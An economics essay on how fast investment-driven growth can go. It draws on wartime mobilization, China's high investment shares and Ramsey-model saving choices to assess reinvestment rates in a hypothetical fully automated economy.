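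In *How to Pay for the War* (1940), John Maynard Keynes proposed that Britain hold back part of workers' pay and release it after the war. Suppose workers earn £100 million, but the shops have only £80 million worth of goods at current prices. If the workers try to spend everything, prices rise by a quarter, and sellers collect an extra £20 million for the same goods. Under Keynes's plan, the government would instead keep the £20 million in accounts for the workers. They would consume no less than under inflation, and they would own a claim on later output that would otherwise have gone to the sellers. Keynes planned to exempt the poorest and to release the money when a postwar slump threatened. Britain adopted a much smaller version in 1941, which treated part of people's income tax as a credit to be repaid after the war.

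In Keynes's example, how far consumption falls depends on how much output the government diverts, and who is richer afterward depends on how the government pays for it.

### Government factories and the growth of aircraft production

American companies hesitated to build plants that might be useless once the war ended, so the government paid for most of them and let private companies run them. Official statistics on private capital left these plants out, as the economist Robert Gordon pointed out in his 1969 paper *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid*. The $45 billion covers 1940 to 1965, but most of it was spent during the war.

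*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) uses Gordon's numbers to correct the manufacturing data. Government plants added 8 percent to the private capital stock in manufacturing in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that government investment raised the whole economy's productive capacity by as much as 50 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because Gordon's figures show an increase of that size only in manufacturing, which was less than a third of the economy.

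Aircraft production was slow to build up. Britain and France were ordering American planes and helping to pay for new plants before the United States entered the war, but by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, US factories had completed only one in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build between 1940 and 1945. The next table gives average monthly output of combat aircraft, calculated from Harrison's annual totals.

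| Country | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,400 (December) | 2,100 | 4,500 | 6,200 | 4,700 |
| Soviet Union | 1,400 (second half) | 1,800 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 2,400 |
| Britain | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| Germany | 700 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 1,800 |

US output more than doubled between 1942 and 1943 but rose by only 37 percent the following year. Mobilization as a whole peaked in November 1943, less than two years after Pearl Harbor.

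### Did mobilization make industry more productive?

Workers and managers learned as they built thousands of identical Liberty ships and B-24 bombers, and the cost of each one fell. Many economists have thought that these lessons also raised productivity after the war. Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* describes this view and disputes it.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell in US manufacturing during the war. It had grown by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 5.1 percent a year until 1945, a total loss of nearly a fifth. In 1948 it was still about 9 percent below its 1941 level. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, and shortages led them to hoard materials and work intermittently.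 Japan's conquests made this worse by cutting off almost all natural rubber by April 1942, as *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes.

Field accepts that costs fell for each product. Suppose a factory stops making B-24s and retools for the larger B-29. The first B-29s are very expensive, and then their cost falls too. An observer would see costs falling at almost any time, yet the factory might be no more productive at the end than at the start. Whether it is more productive depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and no market existed to show whether it was three times as good.

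The wartime statistics are not reliable enough to determine how productivity changed during the war. Government statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat, and by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was based on hours worked plus an assumed gain in productivity. A later official price index shows munitions prices falling, which would raise estimates of wartime productivity. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is safer because both were mostly peacetime years.

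That comparison also has a weakness, because it counts government plants that may have been of little use by 1948. Based on Field's figures, excluding all of them would reduce the decline in productivity from 1.4 to about 0.5 percent a year. Productivity would still have fallen, whereas it had grown before the war. Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument.

Historians also disagree about why German weapons output surged after 1942. Adam Tooze and Lutz Budrass attribute the surge to steady learning on the job. Richard Overy objects that Britain, with a smaller economy, outproduced Germany in almost every major class of weapon until 1942, which suggests that Germany had been using its resources badly.

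Much of what the United States learned from wartime production was lost because it stopped making the products. For this reason, Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime mass production had little relevance to postwar growth. An automated economy that shifted toward making machines would keep making them, so what it learned should remain useful. It would still have to pay the initial cost of retooling.

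### The comparison in forecasts about robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, use the Second World War to estimate how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The yearly growth factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8 for US fighter production and from 1.32 to 1.91 for Soviet tank production. From these and similar cases, they infer that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That would allow production of established robot types, such as drones and robotic arms, to double every 10 to 16 months.

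For humanoid robots, this method gives an estimate of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. When Denain and Rivière instead count factories and components, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main obstacle is the supply of precision gears for the joints. Such shortages can take years to fix even with enormous public funding, as when the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Both estimates assume that people still run the factories.

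Wartime production is a reasonably good guide to how fast output of a single product can rise, but a much weaker guide to how fast a whole economy can grow. Monthly US aircraft output more than quadrupled between December 1941 and 1944, while total output grew by only about 7 percent a year over roughly the same period. Aircraft makers could draw workers, metal and machine tools from a much larger economy. Robot makers could do the same at first, but not once robots and the things needed to build them made up most of production.

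The war is more informative about how quickly an economy can change its mix of industries, a speed that limits early growth in Binder's model. According to Harrison, the share of workers in metalworking, engineering, shipbuilding, weapons and chemicals rose from 8 to 19 percent in the United States between 1940 and 1943, and from 8 to about 31 percent in the Soviet Union. Many of these industries also supply capital goods, and they expanded this quickly even though they depended on human workers.

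Wartime economies also found ways around shortages that would halt production in a model with fixed production methods. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, with almost no effect on weapons production. Manufacturers switched to plain bearings where they could and rebuilt capacity elsewhere. The economist Mancur Olson concluded that few goods are essential in all their uses. But Germany found no substitute for synthetic fuel when bombers destroyed its fuel plants in 1944.

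The war is weaker evidence about reinvestment itself. The US government spent about $17 billion on industrial plants and equipment, compared with roughly $85 billion, after depreciation, on durable military equipment such as warships, tanks and planes. The plants were also often too specialized for peacetime use. According to a 1946 study for the Federal Reserve, the prevailing view was that about two thirds of them could not be adapted to peacetime production. Few of the emergency shipyards sold for even 12 percent of what they had cost.

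Suppose a fully automated economy like the standard example raised its reinvestment rate as much as Britain raised its military share from 1939 to 1941. The rate would go from 25 to 63 percent, and growth would eventually rise from 7.5 to 34 percent a year. Britain's experience suggests that a rich country can redirect that much output quickly. But Britain was facing invasion, and idle workers and foreign supplies softened the loss of consumption. Once the threat was gone, Americans put the freed resources into both consumption and private investment, and both rose sharply.

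## China and the highest peacetime investment shares

China has invested around 40 percent or more of its output for two decades of peace, longer than any other large economy. The share peaked at 46.6 percent in 2011, according to CEIC. With that share, the standard example would grow by about 23 percent a year. China, which still needs workers, grew by 9.6 percent in 2011 and by 5 percent in 2025. Its government now wants households to consume more of its output.

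### How high the share went

The table gives investment (gross capital formation) and household consumption as percentages of GDP. The figures for 2021 and 2025 are from the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), and the last row is an estimate.

| Year | Investment | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 38 | 48 |
| 2000 | 34 | 47 |
| 2011 | 47 | 35 |
| 2021 | 43 | 38 |
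| 2025 | 39 | 40 |

China's investment share of GDP was already high in 1978, when its market reforms began, but much of that investment was additions to inventories. Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, report that these additions fell from 22 percent of investment in 1978 to less than 3 percent in 2005. Over the same period, investment in buildings and equipment rose from 30 to 42 percent of GDP.

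Household consumption fell from 48 to 35 percent of GDP between 1978 and 2011, but it still grew quickly. The economy has grown by more than 9 percent a year on average since 1978, according to the World Bank's *Overview* of China, and at that pace consumption would have grown by about 8 percent a year over the period. China's earlier attempt at forced saving, the Great Leap Forward of 1958, ended in famine, and by 1962 investment had dropped to 15.4 percent of GDP, the lowest in CEIC's records.

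Other East Asian economies reached similar peaks. Japan invested just under 40 percent of GDP around 1970, South Korea about 40 percent in 1991 and Singapore about 47 percent in 1984. All three now invest a third or less.

Some small economies match these figures for other reasons. Factshot's *Country / Investment rate*, a compilation of World Bank data, lists Mauritania at 43.1 percent and Mongolia at 35.5 percent. Mauritania has been developing an offshore gas field, and Mongolia a giant copper mine. Foreign companies pay for much of the investment in such projects, so less of it has to come from domestic saving. In Equatorial Guinea, investment exceeded the whole of GDP in 1996 because oil companies brought in so much equipment. Ireland's share reached around half of GDP in 2019, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries.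 These transfers count as investment even though nothing is built in Ireland.

### Where the savings came from

China financed its investment from national saving, which rose from 33 percent of GDP in 1983 to 51 percent in 2008, according to World Bank data in *China: Savings, percent of GDP*. The country lent the excess saving abroad.

Households save for old age and illness, and migrant workers have an additional reason to save because many live in cities without an urban *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to local schools, pensions and health care. The IMF finds that they save more than registered residents in otherwise similar households. In 2011, Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang proposed that China's surplus of young men also raises saving, because parents save to buy apartments that will help their sons marry. They estimate that this could explain about half of the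 rise in the household saving rate between 1990 and 2007.

Companies saved nearly as much as households in the late 2000s. State-owned companies paid no dividends to the government between 1994 and 2007, so their profits stayed available for investment whether or not they had good projects. Until 2015 the government also capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. Savers often earned less than inflation, and the state-owned banks lent their deposits at low rates, mostly to state companies and local governments.

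Local governments used land to finance investment. A tax reform in 1994 left them with too little revenue for their duties, but they controlled the supply of urban land. They took farmland at low compensation, sold developers the right to build on it, and borrowed against both the land and the proceeds. Because the law restricted direct borrowing, they set up companies known as local government financing vehicles to borrow for them. By 2025 there were about 18,000 of these, with debts that the IMF estimates at 51 percent of GDP. The vehicles spent about 5 percent of GDP on infrastructure alone that year.

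Private companies had little access to this money. In *Growing Like China* (2011), Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti report that domestic private companies financed less than 10 percent of their investment with bank loans, compared with more than 30 percent for state companies. The paper explains that private companies could still grow faster because they were more productive and their owners reinvested the profits.

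Suppose a private company has 100 units of capital and produces 60 units of output a year. It pays 30 in wages and loses 10 to wear, so its owner earns 20. An owner who saves three quarters of that can expand the company by 15 percent a year. Wages and the return stay constant as the company grows, because it can hire workers at the going wage from state companies, which employ most of the workforce. The private sector therefore behaves like an AK economy until it has absorbed those workers. After that, wages rise and the return falls, as would happen sooner in Solow's model.

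The model also explains China's lending abroad. As state companies shrink, banks run out of domestic borrowers they trust, so they put household savings into foreign bonds. Private firms' share of employment among state and domestic private manufacturers rose from 4 percent in 1998 to 56 percent in 2007, so much of the transition happened within a decade.

### What the investment returned

Bai and colleagues measured the return on all Chinese capital from national accounts. When capital goods and other goods rise in price at the same rate, their formula is

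r = (capital's share of income) ÷ (capital-output ratio) − δ

With half of income going to capital, a capital-output ratio of 1.67 and depreciation of 10 percent, the return to capital is 0.50/1.67 − 0.10, or 20 percent. "The Return to Capital in China" found that China's return averaged roughly 25 percent from 1979 to 1992 and stayed near 20 percent after 1998, even as the investment share rose by 8 percentage points. The return was higher than in most of the 52 economies compared, and the paper found no evidence that China was investing too much.

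Their estimate depends on what counts as capital and income. Subtracting taxes lowers the return by about 10 percentage points, and counting inventories as capital lowers it by another 5 in the later years, while leaving out urban housing raises it by about 5. With all three changes the return is around 10 percent, though it was rising when the data ended in 2005. Some measured profit may also reflect market power. If companies charge 10 percent more than their costs, the 20 percent in the example falls to 14.

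China's capital was about as productive as capital in the standard example. According to Bai and colleagues' figures, each unit produced 0.72 units of output a year in 1978 and 0.58 in 2005, with depreciation of 10 to 12 percent. Its owners earned 20 percent instead of 60 mainly because workers received about half of the output.

Returns fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government responded to the collapse in exports with a huge construction program. Bai and Qiong Zhang later estimated that the after-tax return stayed at 8 to 10 percent from 2000 to 2008 but was 2.7 percent in 2012.

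Another common measure divides the investment share by the growth rate, which gives the points of GDP a country invests for each point of growth.

| Year | Investment share | Growth | Investment per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 43% | 11.4% | 3.8 |
| 2011 | 46.6% | 9.6% | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 38.8% | 5.0% | 7.8 |

The doubling since 2005 looks like proof of waste, but part of it is arithmetic. When an economy grows slowly, more of its investment only replaces old capital. If capital and output grow at the same rate g, the measure equals

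(capital-output ratio) × (1 + δ/g)

With a capital-output ratio of 1.7 and depreciation of 10.5 percent, the investment share divided by the growth rate is 3.5 when growth is 10 percent and 5.3 when growth is 5 percent, although capital is equally productive in both cases. For it to reach 7.8 at 5 percent growth, the capital-output ratio would have to be about 2.5, or 0.4 units of output per unit of capital instead of 0.6. So China's capital seems to have become less productive, but by about a third rather than half.

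The result is worse if official growth figures are too high. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) estimates that the economy grew by only 2.5 to 3 percent in 2025. Investment per point of growth would then be 13 or more.

### Did China invest too much?

In a 2012 IMF working paper, *Is China Over-Investing and Does it Matter?*, Il Houng Lee, Murtaza Syed and Liu Xueyan compared China's investment with what other countries' experience would predict and found it too high by nearly 10 percent of GDP. They thought a financial crisis was unlikely because China was not relying on foreign lenders. But households and smaller companies bore the cost, in effect transferring about 4 percent of GDP a year to large borrowers, largely through low interest rates.

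Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, makes a broader version of the argument in *Avoiding the Fall* (2013). In his account, low deposit rates, a cheap currency and wages that lagged behind productivity all moved income from households to builders and manufacturers. This worked well while China was so short of roads, power plants and factories that almost any project paid off. Later projects often cost more than they were worth, but officials had growth targets to meet, and banks kept lending. GDP counts an unnecessary bridge at its construction cost, so the loss appears only as debt that the project can't repay. China's debt outside the financial sector rose from 272 percent of GDP in 2020 to 313 percent in 2025, according to the IMF.

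Defenders of high investment replied that China was still poor in capital. Around 2010 the average Chinese worker had only a small fraction of the equipment and buildings an American worker had, so there seemed to be decades of useful investment left. But Bai and colleagues note, following the economist Robert Lucas, that a country may have little capital per worker because poor technology, limited schooling or weak institutions keep the return low, in which case adding capital won't help much. Pettis likewise argues that what matters is how much capital a country's institutions can put to good use.

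The fall in returns after 2008 favors the critics, at least for investment made in those years. It isn't conclusive, because returns measured from profits exclude a railway's benefits to people who don't pay its owner, and 2012 may have been too early to judge projects built to last for decades.

IMF staff now describe "decades of overinvestment" in China. They estimate that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favored industries cost about 4 percent of GDP in 2023, and that industrial policy lowers GDP by about 2 percent because it steers resources to less productive uses. Chinese officials consider the subsidy estimate too high because the staff extrapolated from publicly listed companies, which receive more support than others.

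### The argument over East Asia's growth

Economists had already argued about whether investment alone can make a country rich when they studied China's neighbors. Growth accounting divides growth into parts:

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labor growth + productivity growth

Here α is capital's share of income. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young applied this formula to Singapore from 1966 to 1990. Capital grew by 11.5 percent a year and labor by 5.7 percent, counting better education as more labor. With α at 0.49, capital and labor together accounted for 8.5 points of the 8.7 percent annual growth in output, leaving only 0.2 points for productivity. Productivity grew by roughly 2 percent a year in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, which was respectable but not exceptional.

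In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman used Young's early results to compare Singapore to the Soviet Union. Singapore had raised its investment share from 11 to more than 40 percent and the employed share of its population from 27 to 51 percent. It couldn't repeat either increase, so Krugman expected growth to slow.

Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of Bai's coauthors, objected in 2002 that Singapore's return on capital should have fallen steeply if the country had accumulated so much capital with so little productivity growth. He found from market evidence that the return had stayed roughly constant, which implies that productivity grew more than 2 percentage points a year faster than Young's method suggests. For South Korea and Hong Kong, the two methods gave roughly the same results.

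Growth accounting also credits capital with growth from investment that occurs only because technology has improved. In Solow's model, if technology raises output per worker by 2 percent a year and capital receives a third of income, the formula attributes a third of that growth to capital, even though output per worker would not grow without new technology. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack argued similarly that the hard part for East Asian companies was learning to use modern equipment, and that investment was profitable because they learned.

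Singapore's economy did not stagnate as the Soviet Union's did, and its output per person has since passed that of the United States. But Krugman's reasoning was sound for an economy that runs out of workers to add. Under full automation, α would be one, and the formula would attribute all growth to capital even if growth never slowed.

### The turn toward consumption

China's investment share has fallen since 2020 because people bought fewer new apartments. Housing investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, according to the IMF, while total investment fell by 3.5 percentage points. Other investment therefore rose by nearly 3 points, much of it in factories whose products Chinese consumers did not buy.

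The decline has since spread. Fixed-asset investment, a monthly measure, was 8.1 percent lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Investment fell by 21.6 percent in property development, 5.1 percent in infrastructure and 2.9 percent in manufacturing, but rose by 13.8 percent in integrated circuits. A spokesperson for the statistics bureau attributed the fall mainly to a new stage of development and industrial restructuring. Yu (2026), in *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, cites the property slump and a lack of money for infrastructure.

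Fixed-asset investment can mislead because it includes purchases of land and used equipment and leaves out small projects. Capital formation, which corrects for both, still accounted for 28.1 percent of economic growth in the first nine months of 2026, according to official data in TrendForce's *China* (2026). In 2025, fixed-asset investment fell for the first time since 1989, but official figures in China Daily's *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time* (2026) show that capital formation added 0.8 percentage points to growth. Rhodium Group estimates that capital formation instead subtracted 0.7 to 1.2 points, but it also doubts the fixed-asset data because they have fallen so fast.

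China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 is the first to make a higher household consumption share a goal, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, which puts the gap with rich countries at 10 to 30 points of GDP. In July 2026 the government added a separate plan for consumption. Xinhua's *China targets 60-trln-yuan retail sales, consumption-driven growth during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that this plan promises to raise the share "significantly" but sets no figure. Its target for retail sales is about 60 trillion yuan in 2030, up from 50.1 trillion in 2025. That is growth of only 3.7 percent a year, while the IMF expects GDP to grow by about 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Retail sales would then fall from 36 to 33 percent of GDP, so the household share can rise only if people spend much more on services that aren't counted in retail sales.

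Lower investment does not automatically become household consumption. Between 2021 and 2025, the investment share fell by 3.9 percentage points, but the household consumption share rose by only 1.7. About 1.5 points went to a larger trade surplus, and the rest went to government consumption. The shift toward consumption may have stalled in 2026. Domestic demand supplied 74.8 percent of growth in the first nine months, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner to work on new action plan* (2026). Capital formation accounted for 28.1 percent, which leaves about 47 percent for consumption, down from 52 percent in 2025.

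A large shift toward consumption would take years even if it went well. If GDP grows by 4 percent a year, raising household consumption from 40 to 50 percent of GDP within a decade requires consumption to grow by 6.3 percent a year, while the rest of GDP grows by only 2.1 percent. To consume that much more, households need more income or have to save less. Pettis stresses that more income for households means a smaller share for local governments and companies, which have the influence to resist the change.

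Getting households to save less is slow too. Falling home prices have made people poorer and more cautious, and the household saving rate rose slightly in 2025, to 32 percent of disposable income, according to an Economist article that cnyes reposted in Chinese. The IMF estimates that doubling social spending in the more rural regions would raise the consumption share by 1.8 percentage points, at a cost of 1 percent of GDP a year. Giving urban registration to 100 million migrants would add another point. Chinese officials agree with the aim but think that culture, demographics and the country's stage of development will keep saving high for a long time. The IMF projects that China will still invest 39 percent of its output in 2030.

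## How much an owner facing high returns would save

Chinese households save for old age and illness, and Chinese officials invest to meet growth targets. Owners of machines in a fully automated economy would have a different reason to reinvest, the return itself. In the standard example, capital yields 60 percent a year after depreciation, compounded continuously. Someone who puts off consuming one unit of output can consume 1.8 units a year later, or about 400 after ten years. Such a return might persuade people to live modestly now, but it might also make them feel rich enough to spend more. Economists usually study this choice with a model that grew out of a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey.

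### The Ramsey problem

An owner of machines repeatedly chooses how much of the machines' output to consume and how much to turn into more machines. The owner wants to maximize total well-being over an unlimited future, their own or their descendants'. The best plan depends on two of the owner's preferences. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less well-being counts for each year it lies in the future. Curvature, η, is how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. To someone who consumes c, an extra unit is worth c^(−η), so if consumption doubles, the next unit is worth half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

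Suppose the owner invests one more unit now and consumes the proceeds a year later. The cost is c₀^(−η). The investment grows to e^r units, each worth c₁^(−η), and the owner discounts their value by e^(−ρ). On the best plan, cost and benefit are equal, since otherwise the owner could gain by moving some consumption from one year to the other:

c₀^(−η) = e^(r − ρ) c₁^(−η)

If consumption grows at the rate g, then c₁ = c₀e^g, and the condition becomes

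g = (r − ρ)/η

In an AK economy, capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly, the owner would eventually run out of machines. If it grew faster, the owner would be building machines whose output nobody ever consumes. Since capital grows at the rate sA − δ, the reinvestment rate is

s = (g + δ)/A

The table applies both formulas to the standard example.

| Curvature (η) | Growth, ρ = 0.10 | Reinvestment rate, ρ = 0.10 | Growth, ρ = 0.02 | Reinvestment rate, ρ = 0.02 |
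|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 58% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 62% | 39% | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 29% | 56% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% | 19% | 42% |

The lowest of these shares is about the share of GDP that China invests now, and most are far higher. The curvature of the utility function affects them more than the discount rate does, because the return is much larger than either value of ρ.

If η is well below 1, the formula no longer gives a valid reinvestment rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses 0.7 as its lowest value. In the standard example with ρ at 0.10, an owner with η at 0.7 would have to reinvest 116 percent of output. This owner always gains by postponing consumption further, so no best plan exists. The owner of a self-replicating factory who doesn't know when demand will end has the same problem.

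### Why a higher return may not raise saving

A higher return means each unit of consumption the owner postpones buys more later, which favors saving. It also makes the owner richer, which favors consuming more now. The next table shows the best plan for an owner of 100 machines when the net return is 20 percent (A = 0.3) and when it is 60 percent (A = 0.7), with ρ and δ both at 0.10.

| Curvature (η) | Consumption, 20% return | Consumption, 60% return | Reinvestment rate, 20% return | Reinvestment rate, 60% return |
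|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 27 | 56% | 62% |
| 2 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 17 | 43 | 44% | 38% |

When η is 1, the two effects on consumption cancel. The owner consumes 10 units a year at either return and puts all the additional output into machines. When η is 3, consumption rises faster than output, so the reinvested share falls. In general, a higher return raises the share if ρ is greater than (η − 1)δ and lowers it if ρ is smaller. At very high returns, the share approaches 1/η, whatever the discount rate.

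*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same growth formula, with the von Neumann growth rate as the return on capital. With plants running around the clock and all costs included, growth falls from 0.59 a year under full reinvestment to 0.32 under the formula, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. At current operating hours, growth falls from 0.45 to 0.23, and for plants that never stop, it falls from 0.95 to 0.57. These results imply that η is 1.5 and ρ is 0.10. With those values, the formula gives (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.327, which matches 0.32 given the rounding in the 0.59.

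A discount rate of 10 percent is high compared with the 0.2 to 5 percent that Growiec and Prettner use. Binder considers a high rate because explosive growth might bring political instability or catastrophe, which would make the future less certain. If ρ were 2 percent, growth would be 0.38. If η were also 1, it would be 0.57, almost as fast as under full reinvestment. In his later article, Binder calls reinvesting half of output "arguably conservative", because countries and companies would have to keep up with one another.

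### What people's behavior shows about curvature

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts η between about 1 and 2 for choices that involve time but not risk. One source is Raj Chetty's 2006 study of how people change their working hours when wages rise. People don't cut their hours sharply, as they would if extra income quickly lost its value. Chetty concluded that η is probably around 1 and that values above 2 are hard to reconcile with the evidence. Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists in 2018 which value to use in models like Ramsey's. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35, but these answers partly reflect ethical views about how to weigh rich and poor generations.

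Growiec and Prettner consider values of η from 0.7 to 2, but one of the sources they cite, Robert Hall's 1988 study, points to a much higher value. Hall found that American consumers hardly changed the timing of their spending when interest rates changed, which would put η at 5 or more. In the standard example, an η of 5 gives a reinvestment rate of 29 percent, not much above today's world average. Fatih Guvenen later argued that such results mostly describe households with little wealth, and that the stockholders who own most capital respond much more strongly. If he is right, the lower values of η better describe what owners of machines would do.

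All of this evidence comes from settings where returns were far below 50 percent a year. Interest rates in these studies were mostly a few percent. Even in China, capital earned at most about 25 percent on average, and ordinary savers received little of that.

Low returns also make it hard to tell different preferences apart. Suppose capital yields 5 percent today and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The growth formula fits these figures if η is 1 and ρ is 3 percent, if η is 1.5 and ρ is 2 percent, or if η is 2 and ρ is 1 percent. At a return of 60 percent, these three pairs imply reinvestment rates of 96, 70 and 56 percent.

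The formula also assumes that η stays the same as people grow richer. When consumption grows by 33 percent a year, it rises 28-fold in a decade. No study has measured how people value extra consumption over such a range.

### Could saving fall fast enough to stop acceleration?

If technological progress keeps raising A, people might respond to their growing wealth by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop growth from accelerating as long as η has an upper limit. They leave out depreciation, so the return equals A, and they let A grow at a constant rate, a. A unit invested at the start then grows in t years to

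R = exp[(A₀/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

The condition for the best plan, applied over t years instead of one, gives

c_t/c₀ = e^(−ρt/η) R^(1/η)

The exponent of R grows exponentially. Dividing that exponent by a large η slows consumption growth but can't keep it from accelerating. In the standard example with ρ at 0.10 and η at 10, consumption grows by 5 percent a year at first. If A rises by 2 percent a year, consumption growth doubles to 10 percent after about 27 years.

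As the return rose, people would give up more later consumption for each unit they consumed now. Eventually they would prefer to save that unit, so they would not keep saving less and less to hold growth steady.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a more extreme result with households that follow the same growth formula. In the model, production generates data, data makes capital more productive, and output becomes infinite within a finite time. No physical economy could do this, but the result shows that explosive growth in such models doesn't depend on assuming a fixed saving rate.

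### Satiation, death, fear and habit

The exception in Trammell and Korinek's result is the case where η rises without limit as people consume more. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar objection, asking who would buy a car every other day. Suppose η is 1.5 at today's consumption and rises in proportion to it. In the standard example, consumption then grows each year by a third of its initial level, so after ten years it is 4.3 times as high instead of 28 times. If A rises by 2 percent a year, consumption growth eventually settles at about 2 percent as well, so this kind of satiation would stop the acceleration.

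An owner can keep reinvesting heavily even when extra consumption would add very little to their well-being. Growiec and Prettner point out that total well-being has an upper limit whenever η is above 1. If η is 2, someone who consumes 100 times the subsistence level has reached 99 percent of that limit. In the standard example, this person still reinvests half of output because the return is high enough to make even tiny later gains worth waiting for.

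Binder expects that material wants would take time to satisfy. Bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without the new goods that cheap production would make possible. But an economy growing at 0.32 a year would expand tenfold in about seven years, so this answers the objection only for the early years. Another reader replied that owners might also want to win arms races or remake the world, and that such projects have no natural limit. Even satiated owners might reinvest their income for lack of another use, unless they gave it away or left machines idle.

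Mortality makes little difference to how much an individual saves unless death is near. In the standard example, an owner with η at 1.5, ρ at 0.10, no heirs and exactly ten years to live would initially reinvest 59 percent of output, compared with 62 percent for someone with an unlimited future. The gap is small because, at a return of 60 percent, ten years is ample time to benefit from the proceeds. The share would be 48 percent with five years left and 8 percent with two years left.

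Mortality could matter more for society as a whole. Today, older people who want to consume their wealth can sell it to younger people, who pay with savings from their wages. Under full automation, the young would have no wages. If they also had no inheritance or other income, the old could consume their wealth only by turning production toward consumer goods and letting machines wear out. Trammell and Korinek cite several models in which retirees who discount the future heavily hold most of the capital. The Ramsey model avoids this problem by assuming that people care about their descendants.

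Fear of a catastrophe that would kill everyone has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With η at 1.5, a 10 percent annual risk lowers the reinvestment rate in the standard example from 62 to 52 percent. It would take an annual risk of about 39 percent to lower the rate to 25 percent, the share the world reinvests today. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may give more weight to extinction than to their own deaths, since children offer some protection against individual death but none against extinction. A constant risk can't stop acceleration, because a rising return eventually exceeds it. To stop acceleration, the risk would have to keep growing with the return, which could happen if new technology is itself the danger.

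Owners who expect governments or rivals to seize a fixed fraction of their capital each year would subtract that fraction from the return. An expected loss of 10 percent a year would reduce an owner's planned growth as much as a 10 percent yearly risk of death. The effect on the whole economy would depend on whether those who took the capital consumed it or kept it running.

Habits would reduce saving at first. Suppose people get no benefit from consumption below a customary level equal to half of what they consume now. If η is 1.5 for consumption above that level, it is effectively 3 for total consumption initially. In the standard example, consumption growth then starts at 17 percent a year and approaches 33 percent as consumption rises far above the customary level.

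Habits can raise saving in the long run if people keep getting used to higher consumption, because extra consumption then loses its value more slowly. Suppose well-being depends on consumption divided by the square root of its customary level, and that level rises along with consumption. An η of 3 then has the same effect on long-run growth as an η of 2 without habits, which raises the reinvestment rate from 38 percent to 50 percent.

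### Saving before automation is complete

Owners will also have to choose how much to invest while people still work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the economy, extends the Ramsey problem to this period. A planner chooses how much the economy consumes and how much it invests in chips and data centers, research on hardware and software, and other capital. Investment in AI automates more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment easier and more worthwhile. Expanding capital quickly costs more per unit, so the planner spreads investment over time.

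In the basic version, the planner knows how much computing power automation will require. Users can make the planner uncertain about this, so that it updates its beliefs as AI develops, and Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment. Users can also make the planner ignore some of the benefits research brings to others, as private investors do, and it then invests too little in AI. The simulation has only one kind of household and no competing companies, so it is better suited to studying how much society should invest than to predicting how much owners will invest.

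During the transition to full automation, wages still fund some investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when saving out of income from capital and AI labor is enough to finance further automation on its own.

People who expect to be much richer soon have a reason to save less now, but they may also save more to secure a place in the new economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models both motives. Identical households don't know when AI will replace all human labor. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI workers. A household with capital k, in an economy where the average is K, receives AI workers in proportion to

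(k/K)^λ

If λ is zero, every household receives the same number. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer receives 10 percent more.

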